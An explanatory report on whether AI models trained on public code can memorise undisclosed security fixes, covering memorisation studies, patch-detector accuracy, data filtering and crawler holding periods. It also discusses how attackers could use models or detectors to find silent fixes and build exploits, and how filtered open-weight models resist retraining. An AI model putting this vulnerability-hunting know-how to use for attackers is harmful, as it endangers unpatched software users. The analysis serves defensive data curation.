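| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 131 days |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because a knowledge cutoff can be earlier than the end of the training data. Anthropic's model page gives the older Claude Haiku 4.5 a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic says the model's training data runs to July 2025. A model may learn little about the last few months its training data covers, because little had been written about them when the data was collected. For a flaw that appears in a single commit, the relevant date is the end of the training data.

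Developers can shorten the lag between a model's cutoff and its release by continuing to train an existing model on newer text. They still have to test the result, but they don't have to repeat months of pretraining. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5 and moved the cutoff forward by five months. It describes the new model as extending the old one, which suggests continued training but doesn't establish it. If a company updated a model every month and released it 30 days after each cutoff, Parcel's flaw could have up to 53 days left at release.

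A model's training data also gets older while the model is in use. In late November, Anthropic's *Models overview* still listed June 2026 as the cutoff for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Unless their training data runs past that cutoff, all of it was more than four and a half months old by then.

### Do models remember something they saw once?

Very small models mostly don't learn facts that appear only a few times in their training data. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with about 42 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. Such a model would recall almost nothing from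 a commit that appeared once.

Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times. Models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored higher on three of the sets of test questions after seeing a question just once. The larger models memorised more than the smaller ones at every level of repetition.

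When the same number of copies was inserted, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, because the copies made up a smaller share of the text. Commercial models are trained on far more text. Wei and colleagues give 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, so an item would have to appear 150 times there to be as frequent as a single copy among 100 billion tokens. This makes memorisation less likely, but commercial models are also larger, which makes it more likely. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger in the largest models.

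Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. A small model briefly learned a rare task each time the task appeared, then lost it as updates from common tasks overwrote the same parts of the network. A larger model had enough capacity for both and learned the rare task gradually. Likewise, among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks. Lu and Zhang's threshold of about ten appearances is therefore a poor guide to a model thousands of times larger.

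How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't alone determine whether a model retains it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model knew at intervals during training. The model learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in an interval and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times. A model will probably retain some of the undisclosed flaws in its training data, but nobody can predict which.

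An attacker also has to get the fact out of the model. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model most of a person's biography, it could pick out a missing detail almost every time after training on 16 copies. It did much worse when they gave it only the name. An attacker who asks a model to list undisclosed flaws in Parcel is giving it little more than the library's name. Quoting most of the patch may well produce the rest, but anyone who can do that already has the information.

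The wording of the copies matters too. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models gradually lost facts that weren't repeated in training, and recalled facts much better when trained on several phrasings of them. A silent fix usually has one description, repeated word for word in mirrors and other copies of the repository. Builders of training data often remove such duplicates. The Chromium report that was made public too early had several descriptions, because journalists and forum users wrote about it in their own words. A model is more likely to remember that report than Parcel's commit, but the publicity also warned Google and the browser's users. Models will tend to remember best the flaws that defenders have also heard about.

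Continued training may weaken this reassurance. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. Developers shuffle the data in ordinary pretraining, so a recent commit can appear at any point, but when they continue training on new text, recent commits come last. So continued training, which shortens the release lag, can also make the newest material easier for the model to recall.

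Further updates may then erase those items. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model new facts one after another and tested the earlier ones. The model retained 8 to 9% of the earlier facts when the later ones came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% when they came as varied examples. The way developers present new material could affect whether a model still remembers an old flaw after the next update. Even when the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, it sometimes still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning the fact, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact has been completely erased.

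### Are models better at flaws from before their cutoff?

If training on public fixes gave models useful undisclosed information about vulnerabilities, they should do better on flaws from before their training cutoff than on later ones. Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild*, using security fixes that developers had never reported to the NVD. They gave two models commits made to Java projects between 2021 and 2024 and asked which were security fixes. Human analysts had identified some of the commits as security fixes.

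The answers were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of flagged commits that are security fixes, and recall is the share of security fixes that the model flags.

| Model and training cutoff | Commits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, December 2023 | Before cutoff | 54.9 | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, December 2023 | After cutoff | 58.8 | 39.0 | 46.9 |
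| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, March 2023 | Before cutoff | 41.5 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, March 2023 | After cutoff | 18.8 | 23.9 | 21.0 |

Llama scored slightly higher on commits it couldn't have seen, and Irsan and colleagues found no significant difference. DeepSeek's F1 fell after its cutoff because it raised many more false alarms. Its recall rose, meaning it recognised a larger share of the fixes it couldn't have seen, so the fall in F1 doesn't show that it had benefited from memory.

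Neither model was good at the task, so the comparison can't show much about models that are. Both are small and several generations old. Irsan and colleagues also inferred exposure from commit dates, without knowing whether a given commit was in the training data. The test measured whether a model could recognise a security fix it was shown, whereas an attacker relying on the model's memory needs it to recall a fix without being shown it.

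Pu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a much stronger model. Of their 100 Linux flaws, 58 were fixed before the model's cutoff of 30 September 2024 and 42 after it. The model reproduced 58.6% of the earlier flaws and 52.4% of the later ones. With the model set to reason less, the figures were 48.3% and 45.2%. They concluded that success was not sensitive to the cutoff.

The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. A standard calculation puts the true difference at the higher setting between about 14 points in favour of the later flaws and 26 points in favour of the earlier ones. But many of the earlier flaws had detailed articles and exploit code online before the cutoff, which should have helped the model far more than a bare commit. If that gave no clear advantage, a commit with a bland message would probably help even less.

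Other tests also have too few cases. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 flaws from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. The success rates it reports differed between the two groups by 6.7 percentage points in either direction, which is one flaw out of 15. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three distinct flaws from after the models' cutoffs, so it reported no comparison.

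A better experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a random selection of undisclosed fixes and one without, and then ask both about the flaws those fixes address. Wei and colleagues' method of inserting text at random would work here because it avoids comparing flaws from different years.

### A specific secret and a general skill

Training on many security fixes may also make a model better at finding flaws that its training data doesn't describe. The model can learn most of this skill from old, disclosed fixes. Parcel's flaw is a missing length check, a mistake developers have been fixing in public for decades. Irsan and colleagues describe MoreFixes, a collection that links 26,617 disclosed flaws in 6,945 projects to the commits that fixed them. A model can learn from these commits that copying data without checking its length is dangerous, and can then find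 the problem in Parcel's old code without having been trained on Parcel's fix.

In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered five of 142 flaws without being given a description of any of them. All 142 were disclosed after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have learned of them from public advisories, though some of the fixes may have been public earlier as silent commits. That is a low rate, but models have improved greatly since GPT-4.1 came out in 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. The score could partly reflect memory, but it suggests that the skill no longer depends on knowing about a few recent undisclosed flaws.

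Keeping undisclosed fixes out of training data would barely reduce this skill. To reduce it substantially, a developer would also have to remove disclosed fixes, security writing, and much of the ordinary code from which a model learns how programs work. Defenders would then lose help too, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same understanding as finding it to attack.

### What filtering achieved in biology

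In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning a whole dangerous subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they dropped every document with two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the total. For another, in the final stage of training, they passed the documents with such terms to a classifier, a program that judged whether each was really about the dangerous topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

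The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed material, and no better than chance on one form of the test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on questions about other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. Safeguards that other developers had added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

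Supplying the facts directly was much more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and placed a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models then performed well, because they could still read and apply information they had never learned. The researchers noted that a model that looks up such facts probably gives its user limited help, since the user could run the same search.

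O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts that come from a small number of documents, and works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Parcel's undisclosed flaw is precise and comes from one commit, so removing every copy of that commit from the training data should keep a model from memorizing it. But a model with access to Parcel's old code could still find the flaw by reading that code. Many facts in biology, by contrast, come from laboratory experiments, and a model can't rediscover them by reading the material its user has available.

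Security fixes are also harder to filter by keyword than documents about biological threats, which tend to use specialist terms that a keyword list can catch. A commit message for a security fix, such as "Check length field in parser", reads like thousands of harmless ones, and a filter broad enough to catch it would remove a great deal of code that the model needs.

O'Brien and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and similar tests, whereas an attacker needs a model that can write and debug a working exploit. A model might fail a question about Parcel's flaw and still find the flaw after an hour of trying inputs. *Deep Ignorance* therefore supports the idea that filtering can keep a model from memorizing particular facts, but gives little reason to expect it to make attackers less capable.

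### What memory adds to a live search

Most attackers don't need a model that was trained on this material, because they can give an agent access to the repository. The agent can read commits made after the training cutoff and check its conclusions against the code. A model released 63 days after its cutoff wasn't trained on anything from those 63 days, when many of the fixes that users haven't yet received became public.

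Information supplied at the time of the attack clearly helps. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* tested agents on publicly known flaws in Windows and other kernels, some of them public since 2024. In these tests, agents succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts without a proof of concept and in 113 of 495 with one. The models could use whatever they remembered about the flaws in both cases, so memory didn't make the proof of concept redundant.

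Agents don't always look for such help. *MobileCybench* (2026) searched the surviving records of 124 successful attacks on phone applications and found that agents had looked up a public advisory in only four, all against one application with a flaw disclosed in 2023. In the other recorded runs, the agents may have relied on skill, memory or both, and the records don't show which. But an attacker can tell an agent to read the repository.

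Memorisation could be more useful for fixes that never receive an advisory. Someone searching for known flaws in a library won't find these, and few people will read ten years of its commits. A model that had memorised a suspicious commit from 2023 could show an attacker where to look, and users who had never updated would still be exposed. But the commit may not have been labelled as a security fix, so the model would also have to recognise its importance. The team that presented at BSidesSF had models read changelogs directly, which is more systematic than relying on what a model recalls.

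Flaws that stay unfixed for years are a stronger reason for concern, because they can still be exploited when a model trained on reports of them is released. Those reports may also no longer appear in searches. Archives kept copies of the Chromium report after Google closed it, but a less famous report might survive only in training data. A model that had memorised it could then give attackers information they could no longer find online.

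Memorisation is harder to correct in open-weight models. If a company discovers that a model it runs on its own servers has memorised an unfixed flaw, it can block the answer or replace the model. It can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, and the owners of those copies can remove any safeguards. An attacker could question such a model offline, without leaving a record with a search engine or an AI company, but could also download the repository and have the model read it offline. Memorisation would therefore matter mainly if the attacker didn't know which of many thousands of projects to examine, or if the revealing document was no longer available to download.

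## Can software pick out undisclosed security fixes?

Anyone who wants to keep undisclosed security fixes out of training data has to find them among millions of ordinary commits. Security patch detectors work from a commit's message and its changed lines. Most score each commit and flag those above a chosen threshold. In Parcel's case, a detector would have to distinguish a vulnerability fix from routine tidying using one added line and the words "Check length field in parser".

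### How researchers score a detector

Suppose that Parcel's repository contains 1,000 commits and that 10 of them repair security flaws. A detector flags 20 commits, including 8 of the 10. Its precision is therefore 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result here is 0.53, or 53 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary commits that the detector wrongly flags, here 12 of 990, or 1.2%. Accuracy is the share of all commits that the detector judges correctly. It is of little use when security fixes are rare, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

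Precision and F1 depend heavily on the share of commits in the test that are security fixes. Irsan and colleagues trained one detector on so few examples that it flagged every commit. Half the commits in the test were security fixes, so this useless detector had a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67. In a repository where 1% of commits are security fixes, its F1 would be 2. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on that share in this way, so they are better guides to how a detector would perform on a real repository.

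### From commit messages to agents

The earliest programs searched commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug" (Storhaug, Sun and Li, *Favia*, 2026). In *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), Barth and colleagues showed that an attacker could narrow the search even when the messages revealed little. Firefox's commit messages linked to tracker entries, and a link to an entry that outsiders couldn't open suggested a security fix. After Mozilla made the messages less informative, the researchers trained a program to rank commits by other details, such as their author. An attacker who read at most two commits a day would have gained about five extra months of exposure during eight months of Firefox's development.

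Later detectors were trained on the code itself. VulFixMiner (2021) used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and its accompanying text, and took only the added and deleted lines as input. GraphSPD (2023) turned the code into a graph that shows which instructions can follow one another and where each value goes. For Parcel, such a graph would connect the length stated in the message to both the new check and the copying step it protects, even if many lines separated them.

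*Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMDA, a system that adds a large language model. GPT-3.5 first writes a short explanation of each change. Other models then convert the code, the explanation, the developer's message and a fixed question about security into numbers, which a classifier uses to predict whether the change is a security fix. LLMDA was tested on PatchDB, a collection of about 12,000 security fixes and 24,000 other changes to C and C++ programs. It had a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 13% and an F1 of 78, compared with an F1 of 55 for GraphSPD and 65 for VulFixMiner.

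Most of this improvement seems to come from newer language models, because LLaMa-7b alone scored 77 after training on the same data. Removing the generated explanations lowered LLMDA's F1 by only 1.5 points. LLMDA did worse on unfamiliar code. When the researchers trained it on PatchDB and tested it on a separate set of commits from the video software FFmpeg, its recall fell to 67% and its false-positive rate rose to 34%.

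Giving language models tools reduced false alarms but did not improve their overall performance. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on PatchDB. The models averaged an F1 of 52 when they saw only the changed lines, and 47 when they worked as agents that could request the commit message and further details of the change. The agents wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of ordinary commits, compared with 14% to 26% for the models without tools. Judging by their average precision and F1, however, the agents found only about a third of the security fixes.

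A third version averaged 56, but its prompt included the flaw's CVE number and type where these were known. An undisclosed flaw has no public CVE record, so a filter couldn't rely on this information.

*What Do They Fix?*, a paper by Li, Pu and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a system called DUALLM that tries to identify fixes for two especially dangerous kinds of mistake. These are use-after-free and out-of-bounds access, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, as Parcel did. They accounted for 62 of the 69 public exploits for Linux and Android since 2020 that the researchers examined. DUALLM first uses a large language model to look for hints in a change's message and code. If it finds none, a smaller model trained on the kernel's history examines the change along with selected code around it. Among fixes for known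 CVEs, DUALLM correctly categorized 90% of those with hints and 78% of those without.

DUALLM needs another detector to pick out the security fixes first. In a more realistic test, the researchers combined it with such detectors and ran them on 5,140 patches chosen at random from those applied to a long-term version of Linux in 2024. DUALLM flagged 111 patches as repairing one of the two mistakes, and analysts confirmed 90 of them, a precision of 81%. Many of the 90 had no clear indication of this in their descriptions. The recall is uncertain because checking every patch would have taken too long. The researchers planned to check a sample of 50 patches that DUALLM had not flagged. Even if DUALLM was right about all 50, a standard calculation would allow for errors in up to about 6% of the rest, or 300 patches.

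None of the models in these tests is newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Current models would probably do better, especially since some can now build working exploits from a code change.

### Why detectors miss unreported fixes

Most detectors are trained on fixes that the NVD links to, because each link identifies a commit that fixes a known flaw. Irsan and colleagues tested whether these detectors also recognise fixes that nobody has reported. For Java, they used 784 fixes that human analysts had confirmed in a collection from more than 34,000 projects. For C and C++, they used the PatchDB fixes that came from outside the NVD, along with fixes from FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU.

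| Detector | Training data | F1 on reported fixes | F1 on unreported fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Reported Java fixes | 91.3 | 8.7 (Java) |
| GRAPE, a graph method | Reported Java fixes | 79.3 | 43.5 (Java) |
| CodeBERT | Reported C and C++ fixes | 81.8 | 45.2 (PatchDB), 60.3 (FFmpeg and QEMU) |
| CodeBERT | Reported fixes in 81 languages | 71.0 | 44.3 (Java), 44.2 (PatchDB) |

The first detector's F1 score fell by 90%. Its recall fell from 85% to 5%, so it missed about 19 of every 20 unreported fixes. Training on more than 22 times as many fixes, in many languages, made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it.

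Larger language models had the same problem. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on the same multilingual collection, scored between 43 and 45 on the unreported Java fixes, about the same as the much smaller CodeBERT. Without this training, GPT-4.1 found only 6% of the fixes and o3-mini found 3%. The prompt may partly explain these low rates, because the models were asked whether they detected a vulnerability, not whether the commit repaired one. A model that correctly classified the new code as safe could reasonably have answered no.

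Reported and unreported fixes differ in several ways, including the wording of their commit messages. A simple classifier given only the words in those messages could tell the two apart with 84% accuracy. It relied on words such as "merge", "reported" and "signed", and 15% of the reported fixes named their CVE number in the message. Parcel's message provides little evidence for a detector that learns to look for these words.

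The wording can't explain everything, because GRAPE and the first detector in the table looked only at code. The reported and unreported fixes also addressed different kinds of flaws. Reported fixes often dealt with unchecked input or with web pages where an attacker could insert code. In a sample of 50 unreported fixes, the most common problems were mistakes in managing resources, handling errors and controlling the order of operations. One unreported fix to the database Apache Doris prevented a deadlock, in which two operations wait for each other forever. The developers treated it as an ordinary bug, but an attacker who could trigger it might be able to stop the database. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether such a commit is a security fix, so a detector's score depends on who labeled the commits.

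The NVD's links also contain many poor examples. About 12% of the linked commits were merges, which combine earlier commits. One merge in the database tool NocoDB combined more than 180 commits, and the security fix was a small part of it. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) found 127 CVE records that included both the commit that introduced the flaw and a commit that fixed it. When Irsan and colleagues cleaned up the data by training a detector only on fixes that changed a single code file, its F1 rose only slightly on unreported fixes, from 56 to 58, and fell from 71 to 66 on reported ones.

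Differences between projects may explain part of the gap. When the researchers trained and tested a detector on the same 32 Java projects, its F1 was 68 on reported fixes and 59 on unreported ones. This drop is much smaller than in the main Java tests.

Adding unreported fixes to the training data worked better. Analysts had to find these by hand, so only 627 were available for training and tuning. With all 627, the detector's F1 reached 78 on unreported fixes and barely changed on reported ones. It found 82% of the unreported fixes. Since the test contained equal numbers of security fixes and other commits, it must also have wrongly flagged about 28% of the other commits.

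Irsan and colleagues also report that adding just 100 of these examples raised F1 from 44 to 51, but this comparison seems to mix two different tests. The recall figures for the detectors trained with added examples fit a test of 76 security fixes. The starting detector's recall of 44.15% doesn't, because no whole number out of 76 gives that percentage. Elsewhere, they give a starting F1 of 56 that does fit. From that starting point, adding 100 examples lowered F1 to 51, as precision rose from 50% to 82% but recall fell from 63% to 37%. Adding 300 examples brought F1 to 60, and 500 brought it to 65. A few hand-found examples can therefore reduce false alarms, but a filter that has to catch most unreported fixes probably needs many more.

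Even these results may overstate how well software can pick out silent fixes. The Java collection came from a search for security-related words in commit messages, and analysts then checked the results. Its fixes are unreported, but their messages contain some hint. The search would probably have missed Parcel's fix.

### What a filter would discard

Irsan and colleagues cite earlier estimates that reported security fixes make up less than 0.4% of all commits, and that less than 10% of randomly selected commits checked by hand are security fixes. The following calculation assumes that 1% of commits are security fixes, and that the software has a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 13%. These figures are illustrative, although the false-positive rate matches LLMDA's result on PatchDB and the recall is somewhat higher than LLMDA's.

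| Per 100,000 commits | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 security fixes | 870 | 130 |
| 99,000 other commits | 12,870 | 86,130 |
| Total | 13,740 | 86,260 |

Only 870 of the 13,740 flagged commits are security fixes, a precision of about 6%. A filter that dropped every flagged commit would discard about 14% of the data. If a third of the commits were security fixes, as in PatchDB, the same detector would have a precision of 77%. A detector can therefore do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the commits it flags in a real repository.

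Li and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to check each patch. At that speed, checking all 13,740 commits would take one person 4,580 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

A data filter can tolerate more false alarms because nobody has to check them. The builder loses 12,870 ordinary commits but keeps the other 86,130. *Deep Ignorance*, the biology study discussed earlier, removed about 8% of its documents in one version without noticeably harming the model's performance on other subjects. But a patch detector's false alarms would probably include a disproportionate number of commits that add checks, release memory correctly or handle errors, so a model trained without them might learn less about writing safe code.

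The filter's bigger weakness is that it misses 130 security fixes. These probably include many with bland messages or unusual repairs, and such fixes may also be slow to receive an advisory. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also discard more ordinary code. A filter that performed as LLMDA did on FFmpeg would discard about a third of all commits and still miss about a third of the security fixes.

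A narrower filter would discard much less. DUALLM wrongly flagged only 21 of about 5,000 patches (0.4%) because it looked for two kinds of flaw. Such a filter might suit a builder who mainly wants to keep out fixes for the flaws that attackers exploit most in Linux, but it would let fixes for all other kinds through.

DUALLM takes up to about 30 seconds to classify a patch. At that speed, one machine would need nearly eight years to classify the eight million commits that Storhaug and colleagues collected, and a hundred machines would need about a month. Running a small, fast detector first and sending only the doubtful commits to a larger model could reduce this time.

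The filter also has to find every patch for a flaw. Qi and colleagues found that 1,646 of 25,113 disclosed flaws with open-source fixes had more than one patch. Developers had repaired 830 of these separately in different branches or projects, and 641 had an earlier patch that was incomplete. Developers published an incomplete patch for CVE-2012-0038, a flaw in a Linux file system, 18 days before they completed the repair, when the flaw was still undisclosed. If a filter drops one of these patches and keeps another, the corpus still contains a strong clue to the flaw.

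### Telling undisclosed fixes from disclosed ones

A detector can predict that a commit fixes a flaw, but nothing in the commit shows whether the maintainers have disclosed the flaw. Parcel's commit, for example, had the same code and message on 13 April, when the flaw was undisclosed, as on 15 April, the day after the advisory came out. To drop only undisclosed fixes, a builder would have to check each flagged commit against advisories and CVE records when crawling. A second check just before training would let the builder restore fixes for flaws disclosed since the crawl.

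This check is difficult because, according to Irsan and colleagues, only 64% of NVD reports link directly to a fix. A builder who relied on these links would mistake many disclosed fixes for undisclosed ones and discard them too. Two recent tools try to supply the missing links. They start from a published CVE and search for the commits that fixed the flaw. They can't find undisclosed fixes by themselves, but they could help a builder decide which flagged commits are safe to restore.

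Storhaug and colleagues' system, Favia, first ranks a project's commits by how well they match the CVE. An agent then examines the top ten and searches the project's older code for the flaw. Favia's best F1 was 87 when the researchers compared each fix with randomly chosen commits, but only 56 when they used the ten most similar ones. Its precision fell from 82% to 39%. In the harder test, the agent recognised 98% of the fixes that reached it, but the ranking had already dropped 776 of the 1,857 fixes, so Favia found about 57% overall. Tests with random commits probably also overstate the accuracy of other detectors, including those of Irsan and colleagues, who chose their ordinary commits at random.

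A commit in the VLC media player shows how much a published CVE helps. The commit added a missing check to a function that handles text. Favia correctly rejected it as the fix for a particular CVE, because the CVE described a different mistake in VLC's update function. Two other systems classified it as a security fix because the check could prevent unsafe behaviour. A detector looking for undisclosed fixes has no CVE description to compare with the code.

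In the same study, VulFixMiner, which doesn't use CVE descriptions, found at most 3% of the fixes. It found 56% in Tang and colleagues' tests on PatchDB. The training data and test commits were different, but the large gap suggests that builders should test a detector on the corpus it will filter before relying on a published score.

*Beyond a Single Commit* (Dong, Susilo and colleagues, 2026) addresses fixes that developers spread over several commits. In one case, TensorFlow's developers made a second repair 16 days after the first, with 586 other commits in between. The paper's system, HARPOON, first finds one likely fix for a published CVE. It then searches the 33 days before and after that fix for commits that make similar changes or affect connected parts of the code. HARPOON's F1 score was 93 for flaws fixed in one commit and 75 for those fixed in several. It found the exact set of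 commits for 104 of the 188 flaws in the second group, so a builder who used it to restore disclosed fixes would still miss some parts.

Nobody can fully measure a detector's performance at the time of the crawl, because disclosure often comes late. Han and colleagues describe CVE-2024-11680, whose fix was public on 16 May 2023 but whose NVD entry didn't appear until 26 November 2024, 560 days later. If a detector had flagged the commit in 2023, a test that relied on the NVD at the time would have wrongly counted a false alarm. Some flaws never receive an advisory, so this error can be permanent. A detector may also learn from silent fixes that its makers have wrongly labelled as ordinary commits.

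### Finding flaws in bug reports

A patch detector can't recognise a flaw that nobody has fixed, because there is no patch to examine. Yet long-unfixed flaws are among those most likely to remain exploitable when a model is released. To keep descriptions of them out of a training corpus, a model developer would need a classifier for tracker entries and mailing-list messages.

Researchers have trained classifiers on such text since at least 2017, when Zhou and Sharma used commit messages and bug reports from trackers such as JIRA and Bugzilla, according to Storhaug and colleagues. A report can be easier to recognise than a patch because it may describe an attack in plain words or include an exploit. Reports are much harder to recognise when the people who write them don't realise they have found a vulnerability. The January entry in Parcel's tracker, "Crash on long message", looks like thousands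 of reports about harmless crashes. Zhou and Sharma's data came from reported vulnerabilities, according to Irsan and colleagues. A classifier trained on it may therefore miss unrecognised ones for the same reason that patch detectors do.

Some reports hardly need a classifier. Google had already marked Rebane's Chromium report as a security bug and restricted access to it. A crawler that could read this label after the page became public could exclude the report without analysing its text. Copies on other sites might not include the label, so the builder would still need to recognise their text.

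### How attackers could use the same detector

A detector that helps a builder exclude security fixes from training data can also help an attacker find them. To confirm DUALLM's results, Li and colleagues built proofs of concept for two flaws whose fixes it had identified. They turned one into an attack that hijacked the order in which the kernel ran its instructions, which nobody had publicly demonstrated for that flaw. A criminal could use a detector in the same way. Linux distributors and phone manufacturers could also use one to spot fixes that arrive without a warning.

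Even a mediocre detector can save an attacker money. With the illustrative rates above, it would cut the earlier estimate of $1,200 a day for trying every Linux kernel commit to about $160, while still catching 87% of the security fixes. Missing some fixes might not matter to the attacker, because one working exploit can be enough. A data filter has to catch nearly all of them, so a detector could become useful to attackers well before it is reliable enough to filter training data.

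Publishing a filtered corpus could also reveal which commits the detector had flagged. Anyone could compare the corpus with the original repositories and list the missing commits. At the same rates, the list would contain about one in seven of all commits and 87% of the security fixes, and an attacker wouldn't need to run a detector. A company that keeps its training data private avoids this risk, but the makers of an open dataset would have to hide the gaps, for example by removing many other commits at random.

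## Can a crawler exclude this material without recognising it?

Patch detectors miss many undisclosed fixes and flag a lot of ordinary code. A crawler could instead exclude items by age, address or whether they are still public, without working out which ones reveal a flaw. How well this works depends on what the crawler collects, because a history of changes reveals much more than a plain copy of the files.

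### What code corpora contain

*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of code corpus. A snapshot corpus contains only the latest version of each file, a full-file history corpus contains every version as a separate document, and an edit corpus contains the changes themselves. Most older corpora were snapshots, but builders increasingly use histories to teach models how developers change code. CommitPack, for example, contains the text before and after each of 57.7 million commits.

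Many builders get code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that preserves whole repositories with their histories. It regularly collects from GitHub, other hosting sites and package collections. In early 2025, the archive was one to two years behind, so most of the recent changes were missing. It publishes its full map of files and commits only once a year, and it fails to load very large repositories, such as Chromium's and Linux's, more often than small ones.

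*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus built from Software Heritage's September 2023 data. The corpus includes only the latest version of each repository's main branch, so the source code came without its history. But it also includes issue threads and pull requests. A pull request in this corpus shows the lines a developer proposed to change, the developer's explanation and the review discussion. Issues and pull requests made up about 3% of the 913 billion tokens in the largest training set.

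The next version, The Stack v3, left out both. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, crawled GitHub directly and took one snapshot of each repository, without its history. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025.

Builders of training datasets often take discussions from GH Archive, which has recorded GitHub's public events every hour since 2011, according to Archivarix's *GH Archive*. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) took 590.7 million issues and pull requests from it and kept the 108.1 million that had some response. It also used 2.7 million issues from 16 organisations' Jira trackers. *OctoLong* (2026) used about 2.3 million samples of GitHub discussions from another public collection.

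*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) built programming tasks from these sources. It matched each resolved issue with the pull request that fixed it, extracted the patch from the repository's history, and required the pull request to add or change a test. A task built from a security bug would contain a description of the flaw, its fix and possibly an input that triggers it. Reports of unfixed bugs would not qualify.

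Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web, can pick up tracker pages, mailing-list archives and individual commits. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.14 billion pages collected between 7 and 20 August and published on 24 August. AI developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used its archives, according to an investigation by The Atlantic summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The archives also contain many access keys and other secrets, as the security training organisation SANS noted, so Common Crawl does not check whether a page is safe to copy when collecting it.

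| Source | Commits | Discussions | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Full history | No | Continuous, but one to two years behind in early 2025 |
| The Stack v2 with its added data | Only in pull requests | Issues and pull requests | One release, code from 2023 |
| The Stack v3 | No | No | One crawl, ending August 2025 |
| GH Archive | Some details until October 2025 | Issues, pull requests and comments | Hourly |
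| Common Crawl | Those on pages it visits | Those on pages it visits | Monthly |

GH Archive's entry changed because GitHub removed commit details from its event records on 7 October 2025. Users now have to request those details separately, according to *Commit ingestion*, documentation from the software company Harness.

### A holding period

To apply a 90-day holding period, a crawler records when it first sees each commit or thread. The corpus builder then leaves out everything first seen in the 90 days before the corpus is frozen. Those items can go into a later corpus. For web pages, skipping Common Crawl's three newest monthly releases has roughly the same effect.

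This rule keeps out every recent fix, including those with bland messages that a detector would probably miss. It lets in old reports of unfixed flaws, and silent fixes that many users haven't installed after 90 days.

By the earlier calculation, with an exposure window of *W* days and a release lag of *L* days, the flaws still usable at release come from the last *W* − *L* days before the cutoff. A holding period of *H* days shortens this to

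*W* − *L* − *H*

days, or none if the result is negative. The table uses a 63-day lag and a 90-day holding period.

| Exposure window | Usable period without a hold | Usable period with a hold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 days, as for Parcel | 20 days | None | 100% |
| 181 days, as for some phones | 118 days | 28 days | 76% |
| 756 days, as for some silent fixes | 693 days | 603 days | 13% |
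| 1,095 days, for a flaw left unfixed for three years | 1,032 days | 942 days | 9% |

To exclude everything with a 756-day window, the builder would need a holding period of 693 days.

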